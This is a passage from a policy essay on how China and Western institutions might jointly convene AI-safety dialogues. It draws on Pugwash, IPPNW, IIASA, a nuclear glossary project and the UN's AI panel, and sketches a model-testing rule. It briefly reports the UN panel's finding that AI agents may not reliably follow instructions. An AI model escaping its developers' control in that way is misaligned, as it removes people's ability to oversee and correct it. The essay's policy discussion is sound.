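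Some governments have treated neutral mediators as a threat. Russia arrested HD employee Laurent Vinatier in Moscow in the summer of 2024 and held him until early 2026. In China, by contrast, HD held a US–China workshop on maritime security in Beijing in 2025. That year it also advised the International Organization for Mediation, a Hong Kong body that China helped establish. Chinese institutions clearly find HD useful, so a general suspicion of Western mediators can't be the only explanation.

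Third-party hosting poses a harder problem after a meeting. If a US agency had used a paper from the Shaikh Group's meetings against Chinese companies, the Tsinghua participants would have had to explain to their superiors why they had taken part, and the mediator would have had no standing in Beijing to defend them. A mediator who depends on further meetings also has a motive to reassure everyone, as in Kydd's model. By contrast, Yao and Zhang would face consequences in China if IDAIS misled a ministry.

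HD and Singapore dealt with this problem by giving Chinese people and institutions a share of the work. CISS can vouch for the dialogues it co-hosted with HD, and Xue and Zhang for the first Singapore Consensus. Where the third party kept more control, the public results were more limited. The Shaikh Group's meetings produced no joint text, and the other results were a draft code that experts thought worth considering and a chair's summary from Vienna. The comparison is rough, because the subjects differed and the private hosts may have achieved things they can't reveal. A Chinese institution is also more likely to put its name to a dialogue it expects to go well.

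## What do the jointly led scientific bodies of the Cold War show?

The Pugwash conferences, the model for IDAIS, helped bring about the treaties that their admirers usually cite. For a comparison of conveners, it matters more who called the conferences, who paid for them and who distrusted them. Three other bodies divided the convening and funding differently. A physicians' movement had an American and a Soviet president, a research institute outside Vienna had an American director and a Soviet chairman, and a group of American scientists has met with a Chinese group to discuss nuclear arms since the late 1980s.

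### Western conveners, Soviet guests

On 9 July 1955, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell read a statement in London in which eleven scientists, including Albert Einstein, called for an end to the arms race and asked scientists to meet. Only one signatory, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, was from the Eastern bloc, according to *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), a collection of essays on Pugwash.

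Russell prepared the meeting with the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was a communist, and three physicists based in Britain. Twenty-two scientists met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the meeting. Four of the participants came from the Soviet Union. Scientific Russia's list of Soviet names includes Vladimir Pavlichenko, an administrator at the Soviet Academy of Sciences. No Soviet body had called the meeting, so Pugwash began as a Western dialogue with Soviet guests. Soviet scientists later sat on the Continuing Committee, which ran the conferences and decided whom to invite.

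Some Western critics attacked the Pugwash conferences as a Soviet operation, even though Westerners had convened them. In 1961 the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee, chaired by Thomas Dodd of Connecticut, published a staff report that portrayed the conferences as tools of Soviet propaganda and the Americans who attended as dupes. The historian Paul Rubinson, writing in Kraft and Sachse's collection, notes that Dodd relied on favourable articles about Pugwash in left-wing publications, which are poor evidence of who controlled it. The subcommittee returned to the subject in *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964), a review of Soviet attempts to influence the conferences.

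The charge had some basis, because Soviet scientists had to stay loyal to the Communist Party as well as to their colleagues. But historians in the same collection find that the scientists had some freedom of action, and Western governments also wanted to use the conferences. Before the 1963 conference in Dubrovnik, the British Foreign Office asked whether the Americans planned to get official views into the discussion.

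Eaton's opinions made his funding suspect even though it came from the West. He was one of the richest men in the United States, but he campaigned for friendship and trade with the Soviet Union, hosted its leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1959, and received the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. The organisers tried to keep him at a distance. In 1963, when he wanted to attend an upcoming conference in India, one of them suggested inviting him only for the last days. They still needed his money, and in 1967 an American organiser asked him for $10,000.

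The Western organisers also took care to invite Western scientists from both the left and the right, including some with ties to government. They were careful with the word "peace", which many Westerners associated with Soviet propaganda. Eric Burhop, a physicist who had helped prepare the first conference, stepped back because of his left-wing commitments. Some officials in Beijing may now distrust the term "AI safety" much as officials in Washington distrusted "peace".

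None of this fully protected Pugwash. In September 1964 two American participants asked President Lyndon Johnson to send greetings to a conference. He and John F. Kennedy had done so before, but this time the White House refused. Rubinson thinks Johnson wanted to avoid attacks from anti-communists in an election year.

### What Pugwash did for arms control

The best evidence of influence concerns Jerome Wiesner, an American scientist who attended the 1960 conference in Moscow. He told the State Department afterwards that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a nuclear test ban, and in 1961 he became Kennedy's science adviser. Another Kennedy administration official later called him a driving force behind the test ban negotiations. In 1987 Wiesner wrote that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been "very important" to this effort. The United States and the Soviet Union signed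 the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963.

Wiesner was recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and he had reason to think well of meetings he had attended. Still, he could name what he had learned and what he had used it for, and no one has done the same for IDAIS.

Wiesner's contacts didn't persuade the sceptics. During the Senate hearings on the treaty, conservative senators said that Soviet scientists had lied to him in Moscow while their government was planning tests. Secretary of State Dean Rusk defended the treaty by saying that it was "not standing upon the foundation of trust". Pugwash therefore helped one well-placed American judge what Moscow would accept, but the Senate debated the treaty as if Soviet promises were worthless.

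Supporters credit Pugwash with much more. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Pugwash Conferences* adds the 1972 treaty on missile defences and the 1992 convention on chemical weapons, and Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, adds the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The academy sponsored Pugwash in the United States, and Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted IDAIS in Venice. Some independent scholars also credit the conferences with a part in these treaties. But officials were negotiating at the same time, so Pugwash's contribution is difficult to measure, and a list of treaties doesn't show what would have happened without it.

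Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* says that some Soviet scientists could influence policy as long as the party leader favoured them, while Western scientists usually had little political power. Wiesner was an exception because he took a job in the White House. A Chinese convener with access to senior officials is more like the Soviet scientists, and could lose that access just as quickly.

### Lown, Chazov and the letter about Sakharov

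International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) comes closer to co-convening. The American cardiologist Bernard Lown started it in 1979 by approaching Yevgeny Chazov, a leading Soviet cardiologist he knew professionally (Wittner, 2009, *Another Nobel Controversy*). American and Soviet doctors founded the group in Geneva, and its headquarters were in Boston. By 1985 it had 135,000 members in 41 countries (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

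Lown and Chazov were co-presidents. When the Norwegian Nobel Committee (1985) gave the group that year's Peace Prize, it attached "particular importance" to the fact that Soviet and American physicians had started it together, so the joint design was part of the reason for the award.

Chazov was also a deputy health minister, a member of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the personal physician of three Soviet leaders. In 1973 he and other Soviet scientists signed a letter against Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who campaigned for human rights and won the Peace Prize two years later. They called Sakharov a "tool for enemy propaganda", according to the Nobel Prize website's page on *International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War*.

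After the 1985 announcement, the West German chancellor Helmut Kohl and nine other European Christian Democratic leaders asked the committee not to give Chazov the prize. They accused him of involvement in human rights abuses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kohl Joins Nobel Protest*, and linked the letter to Sakharov's internal exile in 1980. President Ronald Reagan said nothing about the award. Lown repeatedly had to deny that Soviet propaganda was exploiting the group. At a press conference in Oslo, Chazov avoided questions about the letter, saying he hadn't expected any. The questioning ended when a Soviet television reporter collapsed and Lown and Chazov left the podium to help resuscitate him, Time reported.

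Moscow reacted very differently. The official news agency Tass promptly reported the prize, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nobel peace Prize Won by Anti-War Physicians*. Ten years earlier the Soviet media had called Sakharov's prize a reward for "anti-Sovietism", and the government had refused to let him collect it.

This fits the claim that a co-leader close to his government is credible at home and suspect abroad, but the evidence is stronger for the suspicion abroad. A government can celebrate an official's prize without believing what he tells it about nuclear weapons. Better support for Chazov's credibility at home comes from the work of the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who has studied how IPPNW and Pugwash gave scientists and doctors openings to influence Soviet leaders. The suspicion abroad came mainly from conservatives. Most Nordic political leaders supported the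 award, and doctors in some forty countries had joined a group that Chazov co-led.

The letter turned vague unease about a communist official into a specific charge that a chancellor could sign. A doctor who treated the Soviet leadership could hardly have refused to sign such a letter without risking his position. A Chinese co-convener who had once signed a denunciation of a dissident could face a similar charge. Western organisers would need to find out about the denunciation before journalists did, and decide whether they could defend it.

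IPPNW had an American and a Soviet president, but only the Soviet president had his own government's confidence. Lown, the American, could do little to reassure Kohl or Reagan. He had called earlier US–Soviet arms negotiations "a masquerade", and the group had praised Moscow's peace initiatives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Nuclear Doctors' Group Gets Peace Prize*. By the reasoning about biased advisers, a conservative would have learned much more from a retired American general's endorsement.

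### An institute that grew out of containment

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) was a research organisation with permanent staff, and its founders bargained over ownership in far more detail than the doctors did. The fullest account is *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998). McDonald worked at the institute and relied mostly on American documents.

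President Johnson proposed the idea in 1966 as part of a policy of "bridge-building" with the Soviet bloc. McDonald traces this policy to containment, which the diplomat George Kennan had expected to end in the break-up or "gradual mellowing" of Soviet power. The White House seems to have hoped that contact would speed the mellowing or make the break-up safer. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's former national security adviser, toured European capitals in 1967 to gather support, but left this motive out of his written report. The American press release also omitted it when the institute opened in 1972, though the *New York Times* reported that officials admitted it privately.

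A Soviet official who suspected that the institute served containment would therefore have been partly right, yet the Soviet Union joined and stayed. It wanted to learn American methods for managing large enterprises and to raise the international standing of East Germany, whose scientists became founding members. It also gained real control over the institute.

The comparison with China is limited, because the American policy of bridge-building offered the Soviet bloc looser export controls, more credit and easier travel, whereas the measures that China calls containment restrict its access to chips. Moscow could benefit from the policy even if it disliked the aim. But IIASA shows that a government may join a body while still suspicious of the other side's motives.

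### How the two sides divided IIASA

| Matter | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Chair of the governing Council | Soviet: Jermen Gvishiani, a senior science official, from 1972 to 1987 |
| Director | American: Howard Raiffa of Harvard was the first |
| Dues | A third each from the American and Soviet members, with the rest split equally among the others |
| Council votes | Rules that let either the Eastern or the Western group block a decision |
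| Hiring | The director decided, but at first chose Soviet staff from lists that Moscow supplied |
| Cheques | The director and a Soviet deputy both had to sign |
| Publications | No prior approval, but a disclaimer that the views were the authors' own |
| Official language | English only |

Bundy and Gvishiani agreed orally on the two top posts in Moscow in 1969. The voting rule took longer, and a draft of October 1971 required a Council majority that included three-quarters of the founding members. Twelve national organisations eventually founded the institute, seven of them Western or Japanese and five from the Soviet bloc. Under the draft rule, a decision would have needed nine of their votes, including at least two from the Soviet bloc and four from the other group. In practice the Council has decided nearly everything by consensus.

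The two sides' equal power to refuse was cumbersome at first. Raiffa was often in Massachusetts and his Soviet deputy in Moscow, so getting both signatures on a cheque could take a long time. Bundy, who by then ran the Ford Foundation, gave Raiffa a separate fund to spend at his own discretion, and the Council refilled it afterwards.

Using one language avoided the mismatched texts that IDAIS has. Gvishiani announced the rule at the first Council meeting and interrupted a Soviet colleague who began speaking in Russian. A Western chairman could not have done this without causing offence.

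Neutrality was only one of several reasons the institute was based in Laxenburg, near Vienna. The Soviets listed Austria's neutrality among its attractions, along with low living costs and tax privileges. The Americans preferred London or Paris because the academics they hoped to recruit ranked Vienna very low. Laxenburg won partly because Austrian money made it cheaper. The French also needed a formal treaty between governments to offer similar tax privileges, and neither the United States nor West Germany would sign one with an East German organisation among the members. Austria provided a neutral venue and later joined as a member, but it never controlled the agenda.

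### Safe subjects

Johnson's advisers chose problems that all advanced economies shared, such as pollution, hospitals, traffic and factory management. The negotiators agreed very early to exclude strategic topics. Once in office, Raiffa collected suggestions in the members' capitals and picked projects that offered something to every member. He favoured long-range questions because governments seemed less likely to interfere with them, and kept a group working on mathematical methods as a fallback in case they did.

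The Council could be very cautious. In 1974 it rejected as too political Raiffa's proposal for a summer exercise on questions related to the law of the sea talks, including the economics of seabed mining. When two sides can each refuse a subject, they may well settle on uncontroversial ones such as traffic and pollution. That makes IIASA a good precedent for joint research, but a weaker one for a dialogue about what two rivals might do to each other.

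The institute didn't change American export policy either. In 1970 Gvishiani's team hinted in a confidential paper to the American negotiator that Moscow might insist on exempting the institute from the US embargo on computer exports. The Americans chose not to take the hint seriously, and the Soviets dropped the matter. The institute adapted to the American rules, and in 1989 two security experts from AT&T inspected its computers to help satisfy Washington. A Chinese institution that joined a similar body today could expect to share its research but probably not to get restricted chips through it.

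Scientists from the two blocs produced a lot of research together at IIASA, and McDonald considers the effort to build ties between them a success. But he finds little evidence that the understanding individuals gained there systematically reached policymakers in any member country.

### The American withdrawal

In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed halving the budget for the National Science Foundation's international programmes, and the foundation chose to stop paying for IIASA. It cited other priorities, a lack of Soviet reciprocity and poor research. Congress restored the money for 1982. The administration removed it again from the next budget, this time also citing national security.

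In 1981 a British magazine accused IIASA's Soviet secretary of spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it but resigned at once. The institute did no confidential research, so there was little to steal there, but the US government worried about its Soviet staff and computer links. In March 1982 Reagan's science adviser wrote of "Soviet abuse of the Institute" and also cited martial law in Poland, which was unrelated to the institute. American officials still disagree over the secret evidence. Some think it proves misuse, while others call it an embarrassment to the intelligence services.

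The National Academy of Sciences, which had held the American membership in IIASA, left at the end of 1982. Because IIASA was formally non-governmental, a private body could take over the membership. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences did so on 1 January 1983 and raised $1.15 million that year, 57% of the American dues. The Soviet member paid $1.92 million.

The Soviet Union had almost left too. Some officials objected to paying when the American government wouldn't, and the leadership had decided to withdraw. Gvishiani organised a group of party secretaries to lobby his superior, who then persuaded Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, who soon became the Soviet leader. This is clearer evidence of a co-leader's influence at home than anything in Chazov's case, although Gvishiani used that influence to save his institute, not to change Soviet policy.

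The American government rejoined the institute in 1990, after the Soviet threat had receded. McDonald thinks the institute would have been much less likely to survive with only two members. By 1987 the American member was paying about half of its share, and most of the Eastern European members had cut their hard-currency payments. Other countries kept the institute going, but the Geneva talks on AI had no third member to revive them.

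### American and Chinese nuclear scientists

The most direct precedent is the dialogue between the Committee on International Security and Arms Control of the US National Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control. By 2008 the two groups had been meeting for almost 20 years to discuss nuclear arms control, proliferation, nuclear energy and regional security. That year they published the *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, which has about 1,000 terms.

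Each side formed its own team under its own chair. Eight of the ten Chinese members worked at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons, or at a related institute in Beijing. Two of the five American members had retired from US national laboratories. The Chinese group wrote the first list of terms, whereas IDAIS has tended to start from English texts. The teams exchanged drafts by email and held joint meetings between 2006 and 2007.

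The nuclear scientists sorted the terms into three groups. Most needed only a matching word in the other language. Some had one meaning in one language and several in the other, so the teams wrote a common definition and printed it in both. The rest had more than one meaning even within a single language, so the book gives the alternatives. Where possible, the teams took definitions from international documents first and government ones second, which left them less to negotiate. They got much closer to a common text than Brookings and Tsinghua have with their separate AI glossaries.

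Each country also organised its own review. The book contained nothing secret, and the ten Chinese reviewers included a researcher from the armed forces' armaments department, so Chinese officials who feared that the project was a way to extract information had colleagues who had checked it. The two organisations jointly own the copyright.

The funding was less balanced. The US Department of Energy, whose nuclear security agency maintains American warheads, paid for the American academy's study. This doesn't seem to have kept the Chinese weapons scientists away, perhaps because they had known their counterparts for years and had written the first list.

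According to the National Academies, the parent organisation of the American committee, the project led to a glossary that the governments of the United States, China, France, Russia and Britain presented in 2015. This claim comes from one of the project's owners, but it is specific, and governments rarely take up a product of unofficial talks so directly. The National Academies also say that the two groups are now working on a similar glossary of cybersecurity terms.

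### What carries over to AI

A joint AI body could fairly easily adopt equal dues, divided posts and a first draft from the Chinese side. The way IIASA survived would be much harder to copy. In the 1980s the American government distrusted IIASA and withdrew, but private Americans were free to carry on without it. If Beijing decided that an AI dialogue served to contain China, a Chinese academy would be unlikely to raise the dues privately and stay against the government's wishes, so a joint body could survive another American withdrawal more easily than a Chinese one.

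AI researchers have one advantage over the scientists who met in 1957. American and Chinese researchers already work together more than those of any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025). A dialogue between them has less need to introduce people who would otherwise never meet.

Governments don't control AI the way they controlled nuclear weapons. The scientists at Pugwash could try to persuade the same governments that owned the weapons and would sign a treaty, but private companies hold much of the most recent knowledge about AI. Gardels argues that money and security fears have moved control to "the most ambitious and least cautious", and he hopes that the moral weight of disinterested scientists can correct this. Pugwash offers little support for that hope, since its clearest success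 came through a scientist with an office in the White House. An AI dialogue would need people from the companies, who know more but also have products to protect. IIASA could avoid secrets altogether, but it would be hard to discuss how to test the newest models without touching on them.

Bucknall and colleagues, two of whom work for the organisation that runs IDAIS, ask which research rivals could share safely. They worry that some tests contain sensitive information and that certain safety methods also make models more capable. They think shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI may carry less risk. Their Cold War example is a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared the basic design with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. If an equally simple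 safeguard exists for AI, it would be an excellent subject for a joint body.

The other missing condition is rough parity. Equal dues and posts at IIASA suited two superpowers that treated each other as equals, and nobody has agreed that China and the United States are equal in AI. Parity isn't necessary for every kind of cooperation. The United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union when they signed the test ban in 1963, and far more than China when the two groups wrote their glossary. Parity matters more for limits on what each side may build. Cold War negotiators could count missiles and detect most test explosions, but there is no agreed measure of a country's AI capability. However the chairs and vetoes are arranged, a Chinese official who reads a proposal to slow down can't tell whether it would preserve a gap of three months or of several years.

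## Can a dialogue be jointly owned and neutrally hosted at once?

Chinese and Western conveners could control the agenda and the text while a third party provides the venue, carries messages and manages the money. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, worked roughly like this, with the Cold War superpowers dividing the top posts and Austria supplying the site. The UN is trying something much larger with its new scientific panel and yearly meeting on AI. China and the United States take part in both without running either.

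### How the UN chooses members and chairs

The UN General Assembly created the two bodies without a vote in August 2025, through its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Governments had worked on the text since January, and a timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists a fifth reading of the first draft in May.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends 40 names after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and China, the United States and Germany each have two. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members promise not to take instructions from any government.

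The panel elects its own co-chairs. The Assembly's president appoints separate co-chairs for the yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, from among governments' ambassadors. Each pair must include one person from a developed country and one from a developing country.

| Body | Co-chair from a developed country | Co-chair from a developing country |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Yoshua Bengio, Canada | Maria Ressa, the Philippines |
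| Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | Rein Tammsaar, Estonia | Egriselda López, El Salvador |
| Dialogue, New York, May 2027 | Jihoon Cha, South Korea | Mutryce Agatha Williams, Saint Kitts and Nevis |

None of the six comes from China, the United States or Africa. The Dialogue's co-chairs control much of the agenda, because they identify the main topics and write the summary afterwards. In 2026 they also invited governments and other groups to volunteer to lead the thematic discussions, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. The resolution doesn't require governments to approve the summary, so a Chinese delegation can lobby the co-chairs but can't overrule them.

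The UN is therefore closer to a neutral host than to a co-convened dialogue. China shares ownership of it with 192 other member states and has no veto in the General Assembly. The panel's two Chinese members can't block a report either, because the panel works by "broad consensus" and doesn't expect every member to endorse every point.

The 2027 Dialogue will show how far China trusts this arrangement. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the Assembly's president appointed new co-chairs from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis on 16 October 2026. South Korea hosted the two Seoul summits whose texts China refused to endorse, and Saint Kitts and Nevis has long recognised Taiwan. The new co-chairs also have a bigger job than their predecessors, because they must hold consultations in which governments try to agree on priority areas for governing AI. The Assembly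 may then decide, at a review in its session beginning in September 2027, whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

### How China and the United States voted

In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour along with America's allies in Europe and Asia, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

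The United States had asked for the vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. Six months earlier, the United States had let the founding resolution pass without requesting a vote, though it did request one on an unrelated text that day.

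The American complaint resembles the suspicion of containment, but here the leading country fears that others will use governance to slow it down. A forum that reassures Beijing can therefore alarm Washington. The panel has little power to stifle anything, since its mandate requires it to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

### The first report and the Geneva meeting

The panel published its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), about three months after its first meeting. Its members held a three-day plenary in person and more than 60 meetings online.

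The report says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that science can't guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. It also cites recent estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. It describes the divide between countries as a difference in their capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as in their access to it. The report therefore covers both loss of control, which the 2024 UN resolutions left out, and the unequal access that Chinese officials emphasise.

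The panel left out two subjects that matter to the dispute over containment. According to Tanner and colleagues, its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. The mandate also excludes military AI, so the panel does not address Washington's main argument for restricting chips. The panel reads this limit broadly enough to exclude even chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military.

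A summary from Fudan University repeats the panel's description of its work as independent, scientific and non-politicised. Five researchers argued in the online magazine Tech Policy Press that the panel's report does not establish this independence. The UN does publish the list of donors, but a Chinese sceptic could point out that they are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, all American allies, and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy.

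The Geneva Dialogue brought together more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, listed in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI's promise for development, if countries build capacity and weigh the risks
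- the divides in computing power, data and skills
- human rights, especially the protection of children
- the need for cooperation, because no government or company can govern AI alone.

This list omits loss of control and testing before release, although safe and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's four themes. Three of the four areas closely match what Chinese officials ask for. Nobody in Geneva had a formal veto, but the summary was meant to reflect so many governments that it still ended up with points few of them would dispute.

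### Why China favours the UN

Chinese officials explain their preference as a matter of fairness. In September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that governing AI requires "true multilateralism" and a framework built on "broad-based consensus", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

The UN also suits China's interests. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, and many care more about getting access to AI than about limiting it. China often acts there with the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries. When the Assembly created the panel, Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China and asked for "full inclusion of developing countries", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. After the vote on the panel's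 members, China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Most UN members share that demand, whereas in a meeting with only the United States it would be China's alone.

American opposition probably makes the panel more believable in Beijing, because a body the United States voted against is hard to portray as an American tool. Calvert's reasoning about unexpected recommendations therefore applies here too. If the panel warns that developers can't reliably control their systems, a Chinese official has less reason to suspect an American motive.

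China has backed the UN as a place for discussion, but nobody has asked it to accept UN inspectors in its AI laboratories. Its support might weaken if the UN could give it orders. China and the United States could also hardly settle export controls or the testing of American models in a forum to which Washington sends only working-level officials.

### States that neither power represents

A dialogue between two powers can solve this attendance problem, but it leaves out nearly everyone else. According to the panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. They depend on systems they can't build, inspect or fully adapt. If an American or Chinese model fails badly, the damage may well occur in a country that had no part in testing it.

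These countries have good reason to want Washington and Beijing to talk, but also to dislike rules that the two write alone. Suppose China and the United States agreed to require a licence for every model above a certain level, and barred unlicensed models from sale in their markets. A French or Indian company approaching that level would face a rule written by its strongest competitors. India has objected to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades on similar grounds, because the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars the others from having them.

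Third countries also want to avoid having to choose a side. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories concerned with supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, while China leads a new AI organisation in Shanghai. At a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised, several participants worried that the two groups would make discussion of AI governance more bipolar. Many Pax Silica members also wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

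Money matters to poorer states as well. In Geneva, the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress on the promises governments have already made (*First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). A bilateral dialogue on catastrophic risk is unlikely to provide either, but it could publish which models had passed a safety test. That would help governments that can't run the test themselves.

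### Who should do which job

A mixed design would give China and the West joint control of whatever determines the content, and give a third party the jobs that an outsider can do more easily. Most of the nine hosting jobs divide fairly naturally this way.

| Job | Owner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Joint | The complaint that the West chose the topics has no other direct answer |
| Participants | Joint, with each side choosing its own | Each government needs to hear from people it trusts |
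| Drafting in Chinese and English | Joint | Both texts should commit people to the same thing before anyone signs |
| Chairing | Joint, one chair from each side | Neither can declare agreement alone |
| Place and logistics | Third party | Neither side has to accept the other's invitation or depend on its visas |
| Confidential messages | Third party | Each side can test an offer without owning it in public |
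| Secretariat | Third party employs the staff, and the conveners instruct them | Neither side's institute controls the first draft |
| Money | Third party holds a fund, with published donors | No single donor can end the dialogue |
| Publication | Joint, or a third-party summary if talks fail | A veto can't hide the fact that people disagreed |

The UN panel already has an arrangement like the one suggested for the secretariat. Three United Nations University employees help with editing and drafting but answer to the panel for the content. Similarly, in a dialogue between China and the West, a Swiss or Singaporean body could pay the drafters while the co-conveners tell them what to write. That body should be incorporated outside the United States to avoid the trouble that American sanctions law caused for NeurIPS.

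It is safer for a third party to carry messages than to vouch for either side. Kydd's neutral mediator fails because she has a motive to give false assurances. If she only passes on a written offer, the listener still has to trust the side that wrote it, but doesn't have to rely on her opinion.

Funding is the hardest job to assign. An outside fund means Chinese participants don't have to depend on American foundations, but whoever controls it could influence the agenda by paying for some sessions and not others. The conveners could ask for several years of funding in advance, with no conditions on topics. Even a small Chinese contribution would help, because Western donors could then no longer end the dialogue entirely by withdrawing.

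### The cost of two vetoes

Joint control predictably narrows the agenda, because each convener can veto topics. If two conveners start with ten topics and each strikes out four, between two and six remain, depending on how much their objections overlap. Export controls and the release of open-weight models would probably be among the first topics removed.

Each side could have the right to protect one topic from the other's veto. At least four of the ten topics would then survive. The protection should cover only discussion, so both sides would have to hear about the topic but not sign anything on it. The official talks in Geneva in 2024 worked somewhat like this, since each government raised a complaint the other would have preferred to avoid.

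A third-party summary limits the damage in a different way. If the conveners can't agree on a text, the host describes the disagreement without needing either side's approval. The conveners would then have a reason to keep working on a joint text, because otherwise the host will write the account of their failure. They would need to accept this rule before the first meeting, when neither knows which side the summary will embarrass.

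### A hypothetical testing rule

The following proposal is invented, but many people in the field would recognise it:

> Before releasing a model above a set level of capability, a developer must have an accredited outside body test it.

Siddiqui and colleagues found basic agreement between American and Chinese documents that developers should test models before release and that the tests need common standards. They rated the overlap on outside auditing as moderate. American documents treated outside testers as desirable, while Chinese ones treated them as an option for companies that can't do the work themselves. Much of the American evidence came from an order by President Biden that his successor has rescinded. A later comparison of eight jurisdictions, including both countries, also found convergence on testing before release, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on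 AI Governance*.

If a Western institute circulated the sentence to its guests, a Chinese official could object to the word "accredited". If the approved testers were all in London or San Francisco, Chinese companies would have to send their best models abroad. A company on an American sanctions list might be unable to hire an American tester, and so could never release its model.

A Chinese developer could also object to the starting date, because American models above the level might already be on sale, while Chinese models that reached it later would have to pass a test their rivals had skipped. The organisers could answer both objections by allowing a qualified tester in the developer's own country and by requiring models already on sale to pass within six months. But they might never hear the objections, because a suspicious guest can decline to sign without giving a reason.

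A careful neutral host would ask both sides for comments beforehand and make those two changes. But because the host also wants a text that everybody will sign, it may replace "must have" with "is encouraged to have". That wording looks harmless to China but could still bind it more than it binds the United States. Chinese providers of some AI services already have to file their algorithms and security assessments with the internet regulator, and the regulator could easily turn the encouragement into an order. Under the American government's order of June 2026, developers may volunteer to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues explain.

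A Chinese company could therefore say that the same sentence was compulsory in Shanghai and optional in California. The host could add that the duty has equal legal force in both countries and starts on the same day, but neither government would have to accept the addition.

A Chinese and a Western convener can bargain over what the test covers. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, American documents emphasised biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers, while Chinese tests focused more on politically sensitive content. A Chinese company could object to being judged by purely American standards that it had no part in writing, and an American company would refuse to be tested on Chinese political rules. The conveners could test only whether a model helps with chemical or biological weapons or with cyberattacks, where the two sets of documents overlap most, and have experts from both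 countries write the test.

The Chinese convener then vetoes the inclusion of open-weight models, because Chinese companies depend on releasing them, and the Western convener vetoes any legal duty, because Washington has ruled one out. That leaves only voluntary testing of closed models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI already have testing agreements with the US government, so the text would change very little.

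**A mixed design.** Here the conveners keep their vetoes, but a third party asks each side in confidence what it would need in order to lift them. Suppose the Chinese side would accept a test for open-weight models if the wait were short, and the American side would accept a duty if no foreign government saw its companies' models. Neither wants to say so first in public. Once the messenger has established that both offers exist, the conveners can write a fuller text:

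- The rule covers open and closed models that reach a jointly agreed level of dangerous capability, including models already on sale.
- A body independent of the developer does the testing in the developer's own country, using a common protocol.
- Testing takes no more than 30 days, the longest period in the American order.
- The duty has the same legal force in both countries and starts on the same day.
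- Test questions and detailed results stay in the country, and each body reports only whether the model passed.

The third party would publish the list of models that passed, which other countries could use. It could also have both testing bodies test the same freely downloadable model and compare their findings. Bucknall and colleagues considered shared protocols a fairly safe subject for rivals, and a model that anyone can download contains no secrets. If the Chinese and American bodies got very different results, each side would know that the other's "pass" meant little.

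A Chinese open-weight developer would still have the strongest objection. If a closed model fails a test, the company can add filters, but users could remove those from a downloaded model. The conveners could let the developer offer the model through its own servers while it works on a safer version to download. But a Chinese laboratory whose chips gave it less computing power would still take longer to retrain a failed model, however the conveners worded the testing rule.

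Some Americans would object that the rule binds their companies more, because American models would probably reach the level first. Hearing that objection from Washington would give a Chinese official better evidence than any convener's assurance that the rule wasn't an attempt to contain China.
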